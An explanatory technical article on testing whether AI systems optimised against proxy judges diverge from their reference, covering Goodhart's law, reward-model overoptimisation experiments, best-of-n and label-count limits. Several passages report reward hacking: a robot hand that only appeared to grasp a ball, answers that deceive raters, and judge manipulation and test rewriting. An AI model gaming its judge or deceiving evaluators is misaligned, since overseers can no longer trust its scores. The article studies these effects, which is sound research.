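# Testing whether an AI system optimised against a proxy judge has diverged from its reference, and what to do when the reference is disputed

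## Proxy, reference and intended outcome

AI developers often replace human judges with an automatic one that scores outputs, such as answers to questions. They then train the system to score higher, or draw several outputs and keep the one with the best score. The automatic judge is a *proxy* for a verdict that is more expensive to obtain, called the *reference*, which may come from human experts, a larger model or an answer key. In a *divergence test*, researchers find out how far they can trust a proxy by optimising a system against it increasingly hard and scoring each stage with the reference. Optimisation is helping while both scores rise. Once the reference score falls while the proxy score keeps rising, the system has reached *overoptimisation*. Researchers who run the test treat the reference's verdicts as correct, though competent people often dispute them.

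### Goodhart's law

The idea behind the test comes from central banking. In the early 1970s central banks could not set inflation directly, so they tried to control it by steering the amount of money in the economy. Each country targeted the measure of money that had tracked nominal incomes most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships between money and incomes had broken down. *Goodhart's law* (2018), an account reposted on a central-banking blog and apparently written by the economist Charles Goodhart himself, adds that the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart remarked that any regularity observed in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The account describes this remark as a humorous throwaway line based on only limited observation.

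Most people know Goodhart's law in a later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote this in 1997 in *‘Improving ratings’*, a paper on the auditing of British universities that Cambridge University Press put online in 2009. Her wording is catchier, but Goodhart's is more useful here because it specifies what breaks, which is a relationship between two quantities that was observed before anyone tried to change either. A proxy's record of agreement with its reference is such a relationship.

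Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, sort the ways in which the relationship can collapse into four kinds. Scott Garrabrant had drawn up the list in a blog post of December 2017, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, which illustrates it with basketball skill and height:

- Regressional: whoever selects for the proxy also selects for its errors, so a random seven-footer probably plays less well than the height suggests.
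- Extremal: very high proxy values may lie where the old relationship no longer holds; the tallest man on record, at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk.
- Causal: raising one of two correlated quantities need not raise the other, as anyone who takes up basketball in order to grow taller will discover.
- Adversarial: someone with a different goal learns what the proxy is and games it, as a hopeful player might by lying about height.

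### Three layers and two gaps

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that people's real preferences are expensive to collect, noisy and hard to observe. Qualities such as truthfulness and safety are also hard to capture in a simple formula. AI training therefore uses a proxy reward in place of the unobserved objective that developers care about. The survey calls the difference between the two the "proxy gap".

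In practice there is a third layer in the middle, since nobody can score a proxy against something unobserved. Suppose a firm builds an assistant that answers questions about income tax. The *intended outcome* is that people who follow its advice file correct returns. The firm cannot check that for every answer, and some errors would surface only years later in an audit. So it pays a panel of tax accountants to grade a few thousand answers, and their grades are the reference. Accountants are expensive too, so the firm trains a small model to imitate their grades and uses that as the proxy. If O is the value of an answer for the intended outcome, R its reference score and P its proxy score, all on one scale, the survey's gap splits into two parts:

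O − P = (O − R) + (R − P)

The divergence test measures R − P, the gap between proxy and reference, but gives no information about O − R, the gap between reference and intended outcome. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the test with a large model as the reference instead of human labellers. They list as their main limitation that this set-up does not capture the overoptimisation that results when labels fail to match what people intend. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that any inference from that experiment to deployed systems is subject to the caveat that its "ground truth" was itself a model.

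A proxy can pass a test against its reference because it shares the reference's faults. It can also fail partly because it is better than the reference. If the accountants give higher grades to long answers and the small model hasn't learned to do the same, part of the divergence is an improvement. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends checking a finished system with fresh human judgements, adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks. This is sound advice, but fresh human judgements are still a reference and can be wrong in the same way as the old ones.

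### How a system is optimised against a judge

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Developers first train it on a huge body of text, mostly from the web, and then adjust its behaviour in a stage called post-training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the tool most associated with rapid progress in that stage, according to Lambert's (2025) book of the same name. The model whose outputs the developers are optimising is called the *policy*.

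The raw material is usually *preference labels*. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. From many such choices the developers fit a *reward model*, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The standard assumption, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) sets out as part of the usual training sequence, is the Bradley–Terry model. It ties the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B to the difference between their scores:

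P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores mean that raters are equally likely to prefer either answer, and a one-point lead means they prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Because each answer gets only one score, the model can't represent a split among the raters. If 60% of them firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B, the best-fitting lead for A is about 0.4 points, the same as if every rater had a 60% chance of choosing A.

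A *large language model (LLM) judge* skips or shortens this step because developers prompt or train a language model to grade outputs directly. This is cheaper than paying people, but the reward signal inherits the grading model's blind spots and linguistic biases, as Wang and colleagues observe. In mathematics and programming, developers can often use an automatic checker instead, such as a set of tests for a program. Checkers are harder to fool about the final answer, but they don't assess how the system reached it, so a lucky guess with invented reasoning scores as well as a proof.

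There are two common ways to optimise against a judge. *Best-of-n* means drawing n outputs from the policy and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. The policy stays the same, and a larger n means stronger optimisation. In *reinforcement learning*, the policy repeatedly produces outputs, the judge scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the policy's probabilities towards the outputs that scored well.

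Researchers mostly use *KL divergence* to measure how far optimisation has moved the system. It is the logarithm of an output's new probability divided by its old one, averaged over the outputs that the new policy produces. It is zero for an unchanged policy and grows as the policy puts more weight on outputs that the starting policy seldom gave. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues use the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 0.6 for n = 4 and 3.2 for n = 64. KL divergence measures distance, not quality, and a policy can move far from its starting point without changing its proxy score or its reference score.

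Developers also use the measure as a penalty in reinforcement learning. They train the policy to maximise the average proxy score minus λ times the KL divergence, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* explains that the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of outputs on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. The literature often calls the starting policy the "reference model", but the reference in a divergence test is a judge.

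### A worked example with three answers

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example small enough to work by hand, in which a system produces one of three answers to a prompt.

| Answer | Probability | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy score is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious feature on which C scores very high. C rarely turns up in ordinary use, so the proxy looks good. Its correlation with true quality is 0.88, and it correctly ranks 92% of randomly drawn pairs of different answers.

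Gans uses the example for reinforcement learning. The correlation, the ranking figure and the best-of-n results below are fresh calculations from his numbers and do not appear in his paper. Best-of-n on the proxy returns C if C turns up at all, otherwise A if A turns up, and B only when every draw is B. For n = 4 the chances are:

- at least one C: 1 − 0.98⁴ = 0.078
- no C, but at least one A: 0.98⁴ − 0.49⁴ = 0.865
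- four times B: 0.49⁴ = 0.058

Expected quality is therefore 0.078 × 0.4 + 0.865 × 0.9 + 0.058 × 0.6 = 0.844. For any n, the same steps give 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.98ⁿ − 0.3 × 0.49ⁿ.

| n | Chance of returning C | Expected proxy score | Expected true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 0.078 | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 16 | 0.276 | 0.626 | 0.762 |
| 64 | 0.726 | 0.635 | 0.537 |

The proxy score rises with n throughout the table. Quality peaks at n = 4, where selection mostly replaces B with A, as intended. After that, extra draws mainly give C more chances to appear, and from n = 19 onwards the user would be better off with a single random draw. With reinforcement learning, quality also rises and then falls as λ shrinks. Expected quality reaches about 0.85 at λ = 0.02, but as λ approaches zero the policy comes to give C every time, and quality drops to 0.4.

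Ordinary noise in the proxy does not produce such a fall in the case Gao and colleagues work out, where the proxy score is the reference score plus independent noise, and the reference score and noise are both normally distributed. Each extra point of proxy score then brings, on average, a fixed fraction of a point of reference score. That fraction is the variance of the reference score divided by the sum of the variances of the reference score and the noise. If the two variances are equal, the gain is half a point. Because the fraction is never negative, regressional error of this kind can make the reference score lag behind the proxy score but cannot make it fall.

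A falling reference score therefore needs another cause, which could be long-tailed error or extremal effects. Error has a long tail when enormous mistakes are rare but not rare enough to ignore. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines whether over-optimising the measure is merely useless for the goal (the weak form of the law) or actively harmful (the strong form). Gao and colleagues expect extremal effects to explain most of the decline in their experiment. Answer C is an example of such an effect, because it is so rare at first that it barely affects the correlation, but strong selection picks it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that extremal effects are harder to anticipate than regressional ones, because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation scales up. A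 test run at only two or three mild settings can easily miss them.

Gao and colleagues judged the models of 2022 too weak to produce adversarial effects, in which a model deliberately manipulates the proxy, and warned that their curves might not hold for stronger models. In 2026, Wang and colleagues listed judge manipulation and test rewriting among the typical patterns of reward hacking.

### Four ways a reference can be contested

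In the three-answer example, everyone knows the true quality. With a real reference, somebody may object to the verdicts, and the kind of objection matters a good deal.

The simplest complaint is that the raters were careless. For example, one of the tax firm's accountants might grade the last fifty answers late on a Friday without reading them. *The Veto Variable* cites a survey by Casper and colleagues that counts inconsistent and non-expert evaluators among the fundamental limits of human feedback. Errors that come only from carelessness can at least be corrected. If three raters are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority verdict is right about 90% of the time, and a careless rater who looks again will usually accept the correction.

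Looking at an item again does not help when it allows several reasonable ratings, a condition called *rating indeterminacy*. Two careful accountants may give an answer 3 and 4 out of 5 for how clear it is to a beginner, and each may consider the other's rating fair. The average of 3.5 then summarises their ratings rather than giving a better estimate of a single correct one, so a proxy rating of 4 is not an error.

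Groups can also disagree on principle, with each thinking the other is wrong. Some accountants think an adviser should mention every lawful way to pay less tax, while others think an adviser should steer people away from lawful but aggressive schemes. Gans represents this kind of disagreement by scoring each answer on several criteria, which each group combines using its own weights. Each group therefore has its own reference. He shows that if two sets of weights favour different best answers, a system optimised hard enough for one set falls short of what was achievable under the other. The same system could pass a divergence test with one group's reference and fail it with the other's. Hiring more raters would not resolve the disagreement, because it would show only which group is larger.

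The last possibility is that the reference can be deceived. Gao and colleagues recall a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to place itself so that it only appeared to grasp a ball, which earned it good marks from the people watching. The equivalent in the tax case is an answer that cites a convincing but nonexistent provision.

These objections are hard to tell apart in the data. Carelessness, indeterminacy and a dispute over principle can all produce the same split in the labels, say 60–40, which a reward model will convert into the same small difference in score. Deception may not show up in the labels at all, since raters who all fall for the same trick agree. Suppose that answer C in the example deceives the reference, which scores it 0.95 instead of 0.4 but scores A and B correctly. The expected reference score under best-of-n then rises from 0.754 at n = 1 to 0.936 at n =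 64, while true quality falls from 0.743 to 0.537. The proxy score rises along with the reference score, so the divergence test does not detect the problem.

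## Small reward models trained on a large reward model's labels

An early divergence test on language models used people as the reference. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) trained a reward model on labellers' choices between summaries of Reddit posts, then trained a series of policies against it with different KL penalties. Labellers compared each policy's summaries with the ones already in the dataset. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse, until the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with the labellers' preferences.

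A test like this is expensive because every point on the curve needs new human comparisons, and fitting a formula takes many points. In 2022, Gao and colleagues replaced the human labellers with a large reward model, and later experiments have copied this design.

### The set-up

The reference was a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), taken from the work on InstructGPT, an early instruction-following version of OpenAI's GPT-3. The starting policy produced 100,000 pairs of answers, each pair to the same prompt, and the reference labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as better, with no noise. The researchers held back a tenth of these comparisons for checking and trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and scored the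 outputs with the reference during optimisation. They scaled the scores so that the starting policy averages zero and one unit is one standard deviation of the reference scores.

The paper prints what best-of-n returned for one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", with a proxy of 12 million parameters:

| n | Answer selected | Proxy score | Reference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a muddled passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
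| 10 | a sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The right answer is a sponge. Best-of-10 selected it, but best-of-100 selected a tornado instead. The reference score fluctuates here because this is a single prompt, and smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts. In the last row, the reference scores the pothole above the sponge, so within the experiment the move from the right answer to a wrong one counts as an improvement.

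### Two formulas for the reference score

Gao and colleagues plot the reference score against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. They take the square root because KL behaves like a squared distance. Two formulas fit their averaged curves:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in reference score over the starting policy, and all logarithms are natural. The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the optimisation method. Roughly, α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation reduces the gain.

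The gain peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gain is β exp(α/β − 1).

By the same formulas, best-of-n loses its whole gain at twice the distance where its score peaks, which is four times the peak KL. Reinforcement learning loses its gain at e times the peak distance, or about 7.4 times the peak KL. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the start, because its slope is infinite at d = 0. The paper acknowledges this and reports that the alternatives tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

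The number of draws needed to reach the peak is very sensitive to β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5 with a gain of 1.25, which corresponds to a KL of 6.25, or about 1,400 draws. Halving β doubles both the peak distance and the gain, but it raises the KL at the peak to 25, which would take about 200 billion draws to reach. If the proxy is good enough, best-of-n therefore won't reach the downturn in practice.

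The number of draws n converts to KL by the formula KL = log n − (n − 1)/n. If the starting policy's possible answers are ranked by proxy score on a scale u from 0 to 1, a single draw is equally likely to land anywhere on the scale, and the best of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. KL is the average of the logarithm of this density, taken under that density, which equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. The average of log u is −1/n, which gives the formula.

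The derivation assumes that the same answer is never drawn twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that in general the formula is only an upper bound. If a policy has just two equally likely answers, KL cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69, however many answers are drawn, while the formula grows without limit. In Gans's three-answer example, the formula gives 3.2 at n = 64, but the true value is 2.4. The formula is close for long free-form answers, where an exact repeat is very unlikely.

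The best evidence for the best-of-n formula is that it predicted results beyond the range used to choose it. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing results up to n = 1,000, a KL of about 6, and it still fit when they ran n = 60,000, a KL of about 10. This extended the range of d by only about 30%, from 2.4 to 3.2, despite using sixty times as many draws. Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores. A developer therefore can't work out where the peak lies from the proxy scores alone, and has to use some reference scores to estimate α and β.

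*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents a theorem under which the true reward from best-of-n either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once. The paper states the theorem for any bounded, non-negative reward, which is too broad. In one counterexample, the half of draws with the lowest proxy scores have a true reward of 0.5, the next 48% have 1, the next 1.99% have 0, and the top 0.01% have 1. The expected true reward is then 0.73 at n = 1, 0.89 at n = 4, 0.04 at n = 200 and almost 1 at n = 60,000, so it changes direction twice. The theorem's conclusion does hold when the true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises, but checking that condition requires scoring the rare answers with the highest proxy scores.

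### Why noise alone does not make the score fall

Regressional error, the simplest of the four kinds of Goodhart effect, cannot make the reference score peak when the error is independent of that score and both are normally distributed. Each extra point of proxy score then adds, on average, a fixed fraction of a point to the reference score. This fraction is the covariance of the two scores divided by the variance of the proxy score. Because the error is independent, the covariance equals the variance of the reference score, so the fraction is always positive.

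Best-of-n selects on the proxy score alone, so a larger n raises the selected answers' proxy scores, and their average reference score rises too. Gao and colleagues prove nearly the same result for errors with any distribution, provided the errors stay within a narrow range.

The measured curves do fall, so at least one assumption must be wrong. The errors might be long-tailed, in which case a very high proxy score is more likely to come from a very large error than from an excellent answer, and the selected answers return towards average quality. The errors might also depend on the kind of answer. For example, a proxy trained on data in which longer answers were always better will keep rewarding length past the point where it helps.

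Gao and colleagues interpret β as mostly measuring this second, extremal effect, and how far α falls below the slope of the proxy score as measuring the regressional effect. A commenter on the forum post announcing the paper doubted that the effects separate so neatly. The lead author, replying as leogao, partly agreed, saying that the noise covered by the proof can be separated out but the rest is "a bit blurry".

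### What moves the peak

Larger proxies help with both optimisation methods. For best-of-n, both constants change smoothly with the proxy's size, roughly with the logarithm of its parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single α fits proxies of every size, and only β falls as they grow. The peak distance depends exponentially on α/β, so a modest reduction in β moves the peak much further out. For example, raising α/β from 2 to 2.5 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5.

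Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Beyond that, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Training for four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave almost the same results as one pass, while a single pass over 8,000 improved the proxies substantially.

A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a better score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and reference. With only two sizes tested, this is weak evidence that a stronger policy doesn't find the proxy's weaknesses sooner.

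The most surprising result was that the KL penalty, which developers add to keep a policy near its starting point, raised the proxy score reached at a given KL without changing the reference score at that KL. For the reference score, adding the penalty was equivalent to stopping training early. The paper warns that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings, and leogao says in the forum thread that they trust it less than their other results. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* shows theoretically that heavy-tailed error can make such a penalty fail altogether.

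KL is also a poor measure for comparing methods, because reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting policy than best-of-n does for the same improvement. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that, on tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning could typically reach a KL of about 10 before the true objective began to fall. A limit of 10 for one method is therefore a poor guide to a safe limit for the other. When Gao and colleagues plotted reference score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

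One common remedy is to collect new labels on the policy's latest outputs and retrain the proxy. Suppose a developer splits a total distance d into k equal rounds, that α and β stay the same in each round, and that the distances add up. Each round then gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and k rounds together gain

d(α − β log d + β log k).

Retraining over k rounds adds βd log k to the final score. The second round adds 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd. Retraining doesn't change the α term, so it doesn't reduce regressional error.

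Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter reference reward model and much smaller proxies. Overoptimisation decreased from round to round, but for most methods the gains diminished after the third, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every design tested. A logarithmic curve would flatten like this, but so would many others. Training each new proxy on the labels from all rounds worked much better than the alternatives. Restarting the policy from its original state each round was more robust, because policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation.

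Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested another remedy, using several proxies at once, in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They reproduced the basic overoptimisation curves with open models and flipped 25% of the labels, since human annotators often disagree at about that rate. They trained five proxies on the same data from different random starts and combined the scores in three ways: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the five. Under best-of-n with up to 12,500 draws, the lowest score and the penalised average showed no overoptimisation, while the plain average still overoptimised when the labels were noisy. Reinforcement learning also needed a small KL penalty. With a single proxy, the KL penalty had to be 20 times larger to stop the decline, and it reduced performance considerably.

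In 2022, leogao was asked whether ten small reward models would beat one ten times the size, and guessed that a naive ensemble would do "a lot worse". Coste and colleagues mainly compare their ensemble with a single proxy the size of one member, so the guess may still be right. Five reward models trained on the same labels can also share the same mistakes.

### A ceiling set by the number of labels

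Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of label count, but *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives one. If a developer has M comparisons and lets the policy move no further than a KL divergence of K, the gain in reference score grows roughly as √min(log M, K). The smaller of log M and K limits the gain, so increasing only the larger one, whether by collecting more labels or by optimising further, adds little.

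The formula comes from a deliberately simple model. There is a large stock of possible answers, and each has a reference score drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each answer relevant with probability p. The starting policy picks a relevant answer without regard to its score. The developer has labels on M pairs, chosen without knowledge of the scores or of the coming prompt, and the optimised policy may use them in any way it likes. Under these conditions the average gain is at most

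σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof handles the two limits separately.

**The limit from K.** Under the starting policy, the chosen answer's score is an ordinary draw from the normal distribution. For any positive number t, the average of e raised to t times its deviation from the mean is therefore at most exp(t²σ²/2). A standard inequality from information theory says that when one moves from an old distribution to a new one, the new average of any quantity is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the old average of its exponential. Applied to t times the deviation, this gives

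t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2.

Dividing by t and setting t = √(2K)/σ, which minimises the bound, gives gain ≤ σ√(2K). The bound rises with the square root of K, which is the pattern Gao and colleagues had measured.

**The limit from M.** M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which on average 2pM or fewer are relevant to a given prompt. The labels carry no information about any other answer, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. At best, then, the policy picks the highest-scoring relevant answer among the labelled ones. Call that answer's advantage over the mean Z, counting it as zero if no such answer is above the mean. The exponential of a maximum is no larger than the sum of the exponentials, so the average of exp(tZ) is at most (1 + 2pM)·exp(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms gives

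t × average Z ≤ log(1 + 2pM) + t²σ²/2,

and the best t leaves gain ≤ σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

The second half of the proof allows the policy perfect knowledge of every labelled answer, so no cleverer way of training the proxy can beat the ceiling. The ceiling rises very slowly, because the highest of many draws from a normal distribution rises very slowly with the number of draws:

| Labels | Ceiling if p = 1 | Ceiling if p = 0.01 |
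|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.90σ | 2.47σ |
| 1,000,000 | 5.39σ | 4.45σ |
| Increase | 38% | 80% |

If every labelled answer is relevant to every prompt (p = 1), a thousandfold increase in labels raises the ceiling by only about 38%. If one in a hundred is relevant (p = 0.01), the same increase raises it by 80%. The paper calls p a stylised measure, and real labels presumably carry over to new prompts in a more graded way than either figure implies. Reaching the higher ceiling also takes more optimisation. With p = 1, best-of-n needs about 5,400 draws per prompt to reach the ceiling set by 1,000 labels, and about 5.4 million to reach the one set by a million labels.

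Aouad and colleagues show how to nearly reach the upper bound. Their method uses all M comparisons to compare every pair among about √(2M) answers, which gives a full ranking of those answers. When both limits are large and p = 1, this comes within a factor of √2 of the bound, even with noisy labels.

For the experiment, a 70-billion-parameter reward model served as the reference. The proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and the researchers trained them on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers apiece and recorded the highest reference score that any strength of optimisation reached. Besides best-of-n they used tilting, which reweights the sampled answers in favour of high proxy scores and stands in for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. For the two smaller proxies they also repeated the tests with noisy labels, about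 a third of which differed from the noiseless ones. They then fitted straight lines to the peak scores, using four different functions of M. These are some of the shares of variance explained:

| Proxy, labels and method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, noiseless, best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy, best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy, best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
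| 4B, noiseless, tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

Growth in proportion to M or √M is clearly ruled out, but the choice between √log M and log M is much closer. With noiseless labels, the paper's tests favour √log M for the two larger proxies and can't distinguish the two formulas for the smallest proxy. With noisy labels, log M fits the smallest proxy slightly better. The choice of formula matters for extrapolation. Going from 300,000 to 300 million labels would add about 85% of the improvement seen between 600 and 300,000 under √log M, and 111% under log M.

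The design also makes it hard to attribute any improvement to the number of labels alone, because the variety of prompts and the length of training increased with it. Aouad and colleagues varied M by adding prompts, always with 300 comparisons each, and trained for one pass in batches of 600. The smallest run was a single training step on two prompts, and the largest was 500 steps on 1,000 prompts.

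The reference scores for the four prompts inspected were skewed, not normal as the model assumes. The optimisation only selected or reweighted samples from a fixed policy, and the paper leaves policy training and human preferences to future work. The more important limit for a divergence test is that the theory explains why the reference score plateaus but not why it would fall. Its ideal proxy gives each answer the average reference score consistent with the labels. For any policy, the average proxy score then equals the average reference score, so raising one raises the other, and optimising past the label limit neither raises nor lowers the reference score. Overoptimisation in the strict sense, where the reference score falls, requires a proxy that falls short of this ideal.

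*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses a related selection model and concludes that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy causes a catastrophe unless an astronomical amount of information went into specifying the proxy. If the agent's capabilities are limited tightly enough, a suitable proxy can still be useful.

### What a learned reference leaves out

All of these experiments treat the reference model's score as the truth. In the forum thread, leogao lists three gaps between a reward model and what people want: the model is less reliable on outputs unlike its training data, it captures even that data imperfectly, and the data may not reflect what people intended. The experiment covers the first two. According to the forum post, the third "plausibly contains a majority of the difficulty of outer alignment", the problem of giving an AI system the right objective.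 For the first two, the paper also warns that a small model may track a large one better than it would track people, because reward models tend to resemble one another.

A more recent experiment suggests that a learned reference can miss repetition across stories. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter reference to predict which of two Reddit stories had received more votes. It was right 79% of the time on stories held back from training. They then trained LLM judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on its labels and used those judges to train policies. In one setting, with a 4-billion-parameter judge and policy, 94% of the stories from the policy's best-rated stage opened with the same line. A person who read two of these stories would notice the repetition, but the reference compares each new story with only one other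 text, which can't show that hundreds of other stories begin the same way.

Raychev and colleagues' main result is about how to choose a judge. Half of their judges gave a verdict directly, and the other half wrote out their reasoning first. The reasoning judges agreed with the reference more often at every size, but in seven of eight matched settings, the policies trained with the direct judges reached a higher peak rating from the reference. The two groups also differed in training method, and the reference was itself a direct judge from the same model family, which may have biased the comparison. A different and much larger judge, shown 80 pairs of stories, preferred the direct judges' policies in 42, close to an even split.

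A comparison within the reasoning group avoids some of these problems because it keeps the judge's size and training method fixed. The researchers saved one 4-billion-parameter judge at several points during its training and trained a policy with each version. The version saved after 250 steps agreed with the reference on 79.2% of held-out pairs, and the one saved after 300 steps agreed on 82.3%. However, the reference gave higher ratings to the policy trained with the 250-step version.

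## A judge that agrees with the reference overall but picks the wrong answer

In the experiment by Raychev and colleagues, the judge that agreed with the reference more often did not train the better policy. Agreement can also mislead when there is no training and the judge only picks the best of a few answers. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, studied a judge whose scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. The judge's choices captured only 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought, although developers often take a correlation like that as a sign that they can safely optimise against a judge.

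The test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous language models. Each prompt had four candidate answers, all from Meta's Llama models. Two came from the same 70-billion-parameter model with the same instructions, one from that model with different instructions, and one from a 405-billion-parameter model. The main analysis leaves out a fifth, deliberately bad answer. According to the paper, the judge was OpenAI's GPT-5, which scored each answer separately from 0 to 100. Every answer also had a stored reference score between 0 and 1.

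### Measuring choices instead of scores

*Global correlation* is the correlation between judge scores and reference scores across all 20,000 answers. *Within-prompt correlation* is the same correlation, calculated after subtracting the prompt's average from each score. It measures how well the judge and reference agree on how far each answer is above or below the average for its prompt.

The other two measures concern the choice itself. *Top-1 accuracy* is the share of prompts on which the judge picks the answer with the highest reference score. If several answers share the judge's top score, one of them is picked at random. *Recovery* compares the average reference scores of three ways of choosing:

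recovery = (judge's choice − random choice) / (best choice − random choice)

A recovery of 0% means the judge does no better than chance, and 100% means it does as well as the reference would. Recovery can also be negative.

Landesberg illustrates the cost of a tie with four answers of quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random pick has an expected quality of about 0.74, so a perfect judge would gain about 0.16. A judge that gives all four the same score gains nothing, however accurate that score is as a description of the group. The same arithmetic covers other cases:

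| Answers with the judge's top score | Expected quality | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 alone | 0.90 | 100% |
| 0.90 and 0.70 | 0.80 | 37% |
| all four | 0.74 | 0% |
| 0.70 alone | 0.70 | −27% |

### Agreement about prompts

| Measure | Result on 5,000 prompts |
|---|---|
| Global correlation | 0.47 |
| Within-prompt correlation | 0.27 |
| Pairs of answers with tied judge scores | 67% |
| Top-1 accuracy (chance: 25%) | 31.6% |
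| Recovery | 21.0% |

The two correlations differ because some prompts get good answers from every model and others get poor answers from every model. A judge whose scores reflect this difference between prompts will agree with the reference about many answers, even if it cannot pick the best of four answers to the same prompt. In Landesberg's data, 81% of the variance in reference scores is between prompts and 19% is between answers to the same prompt. For the judge's scores, the split is 74% to 26%.

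These shares show how little the global figure depends on the ability that best-of-n needs. Global correlation is a weighted sum of the correlation between prompt averages and the within-prompt correlation:

global r = √(0.74 × 0.81) × r between prompts + √(0.26 × 0.19) × r within prompts

The weights come to 0.77 and 0.22. With a within-prompt correlation of 0.27, the second term contributes only 0.06 of the 0.47 global correlation. If the judge could not tell answers to the same prompt apart, and nothing else changed, its global correlation would still be 0.41. If it ranked them perfectly, the correlation would rise only to 0.63. Landesberg shows more generally that any global correlation between 0 and 1 is compatible with any recovery from 0% to 100%.

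Within-prompt correlation is a better guide. If both sets of scores are normally distributed within each prompt, with no ties, recovery equals the within-prompt correlation r. An answer that the judge scores s standard deviations above the prompt's average then scores, on average, r × s standard deviations above average on the reference. The top score is typically the same number of standard deviations above average for the judge as for the reference, so the judge's choice gains a fraction r of what the best choice would. This predicts a recovery of 27% here, compared with the measured 21%.

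The choice of test answers also affects the result. When Landesberg added the deliberately bad answers, global correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge had become no better at separating the four ordinary answers. Recovery is therefore informative only if the test answers resemble those the judge will choose between in use.

### Where the reference scores came from

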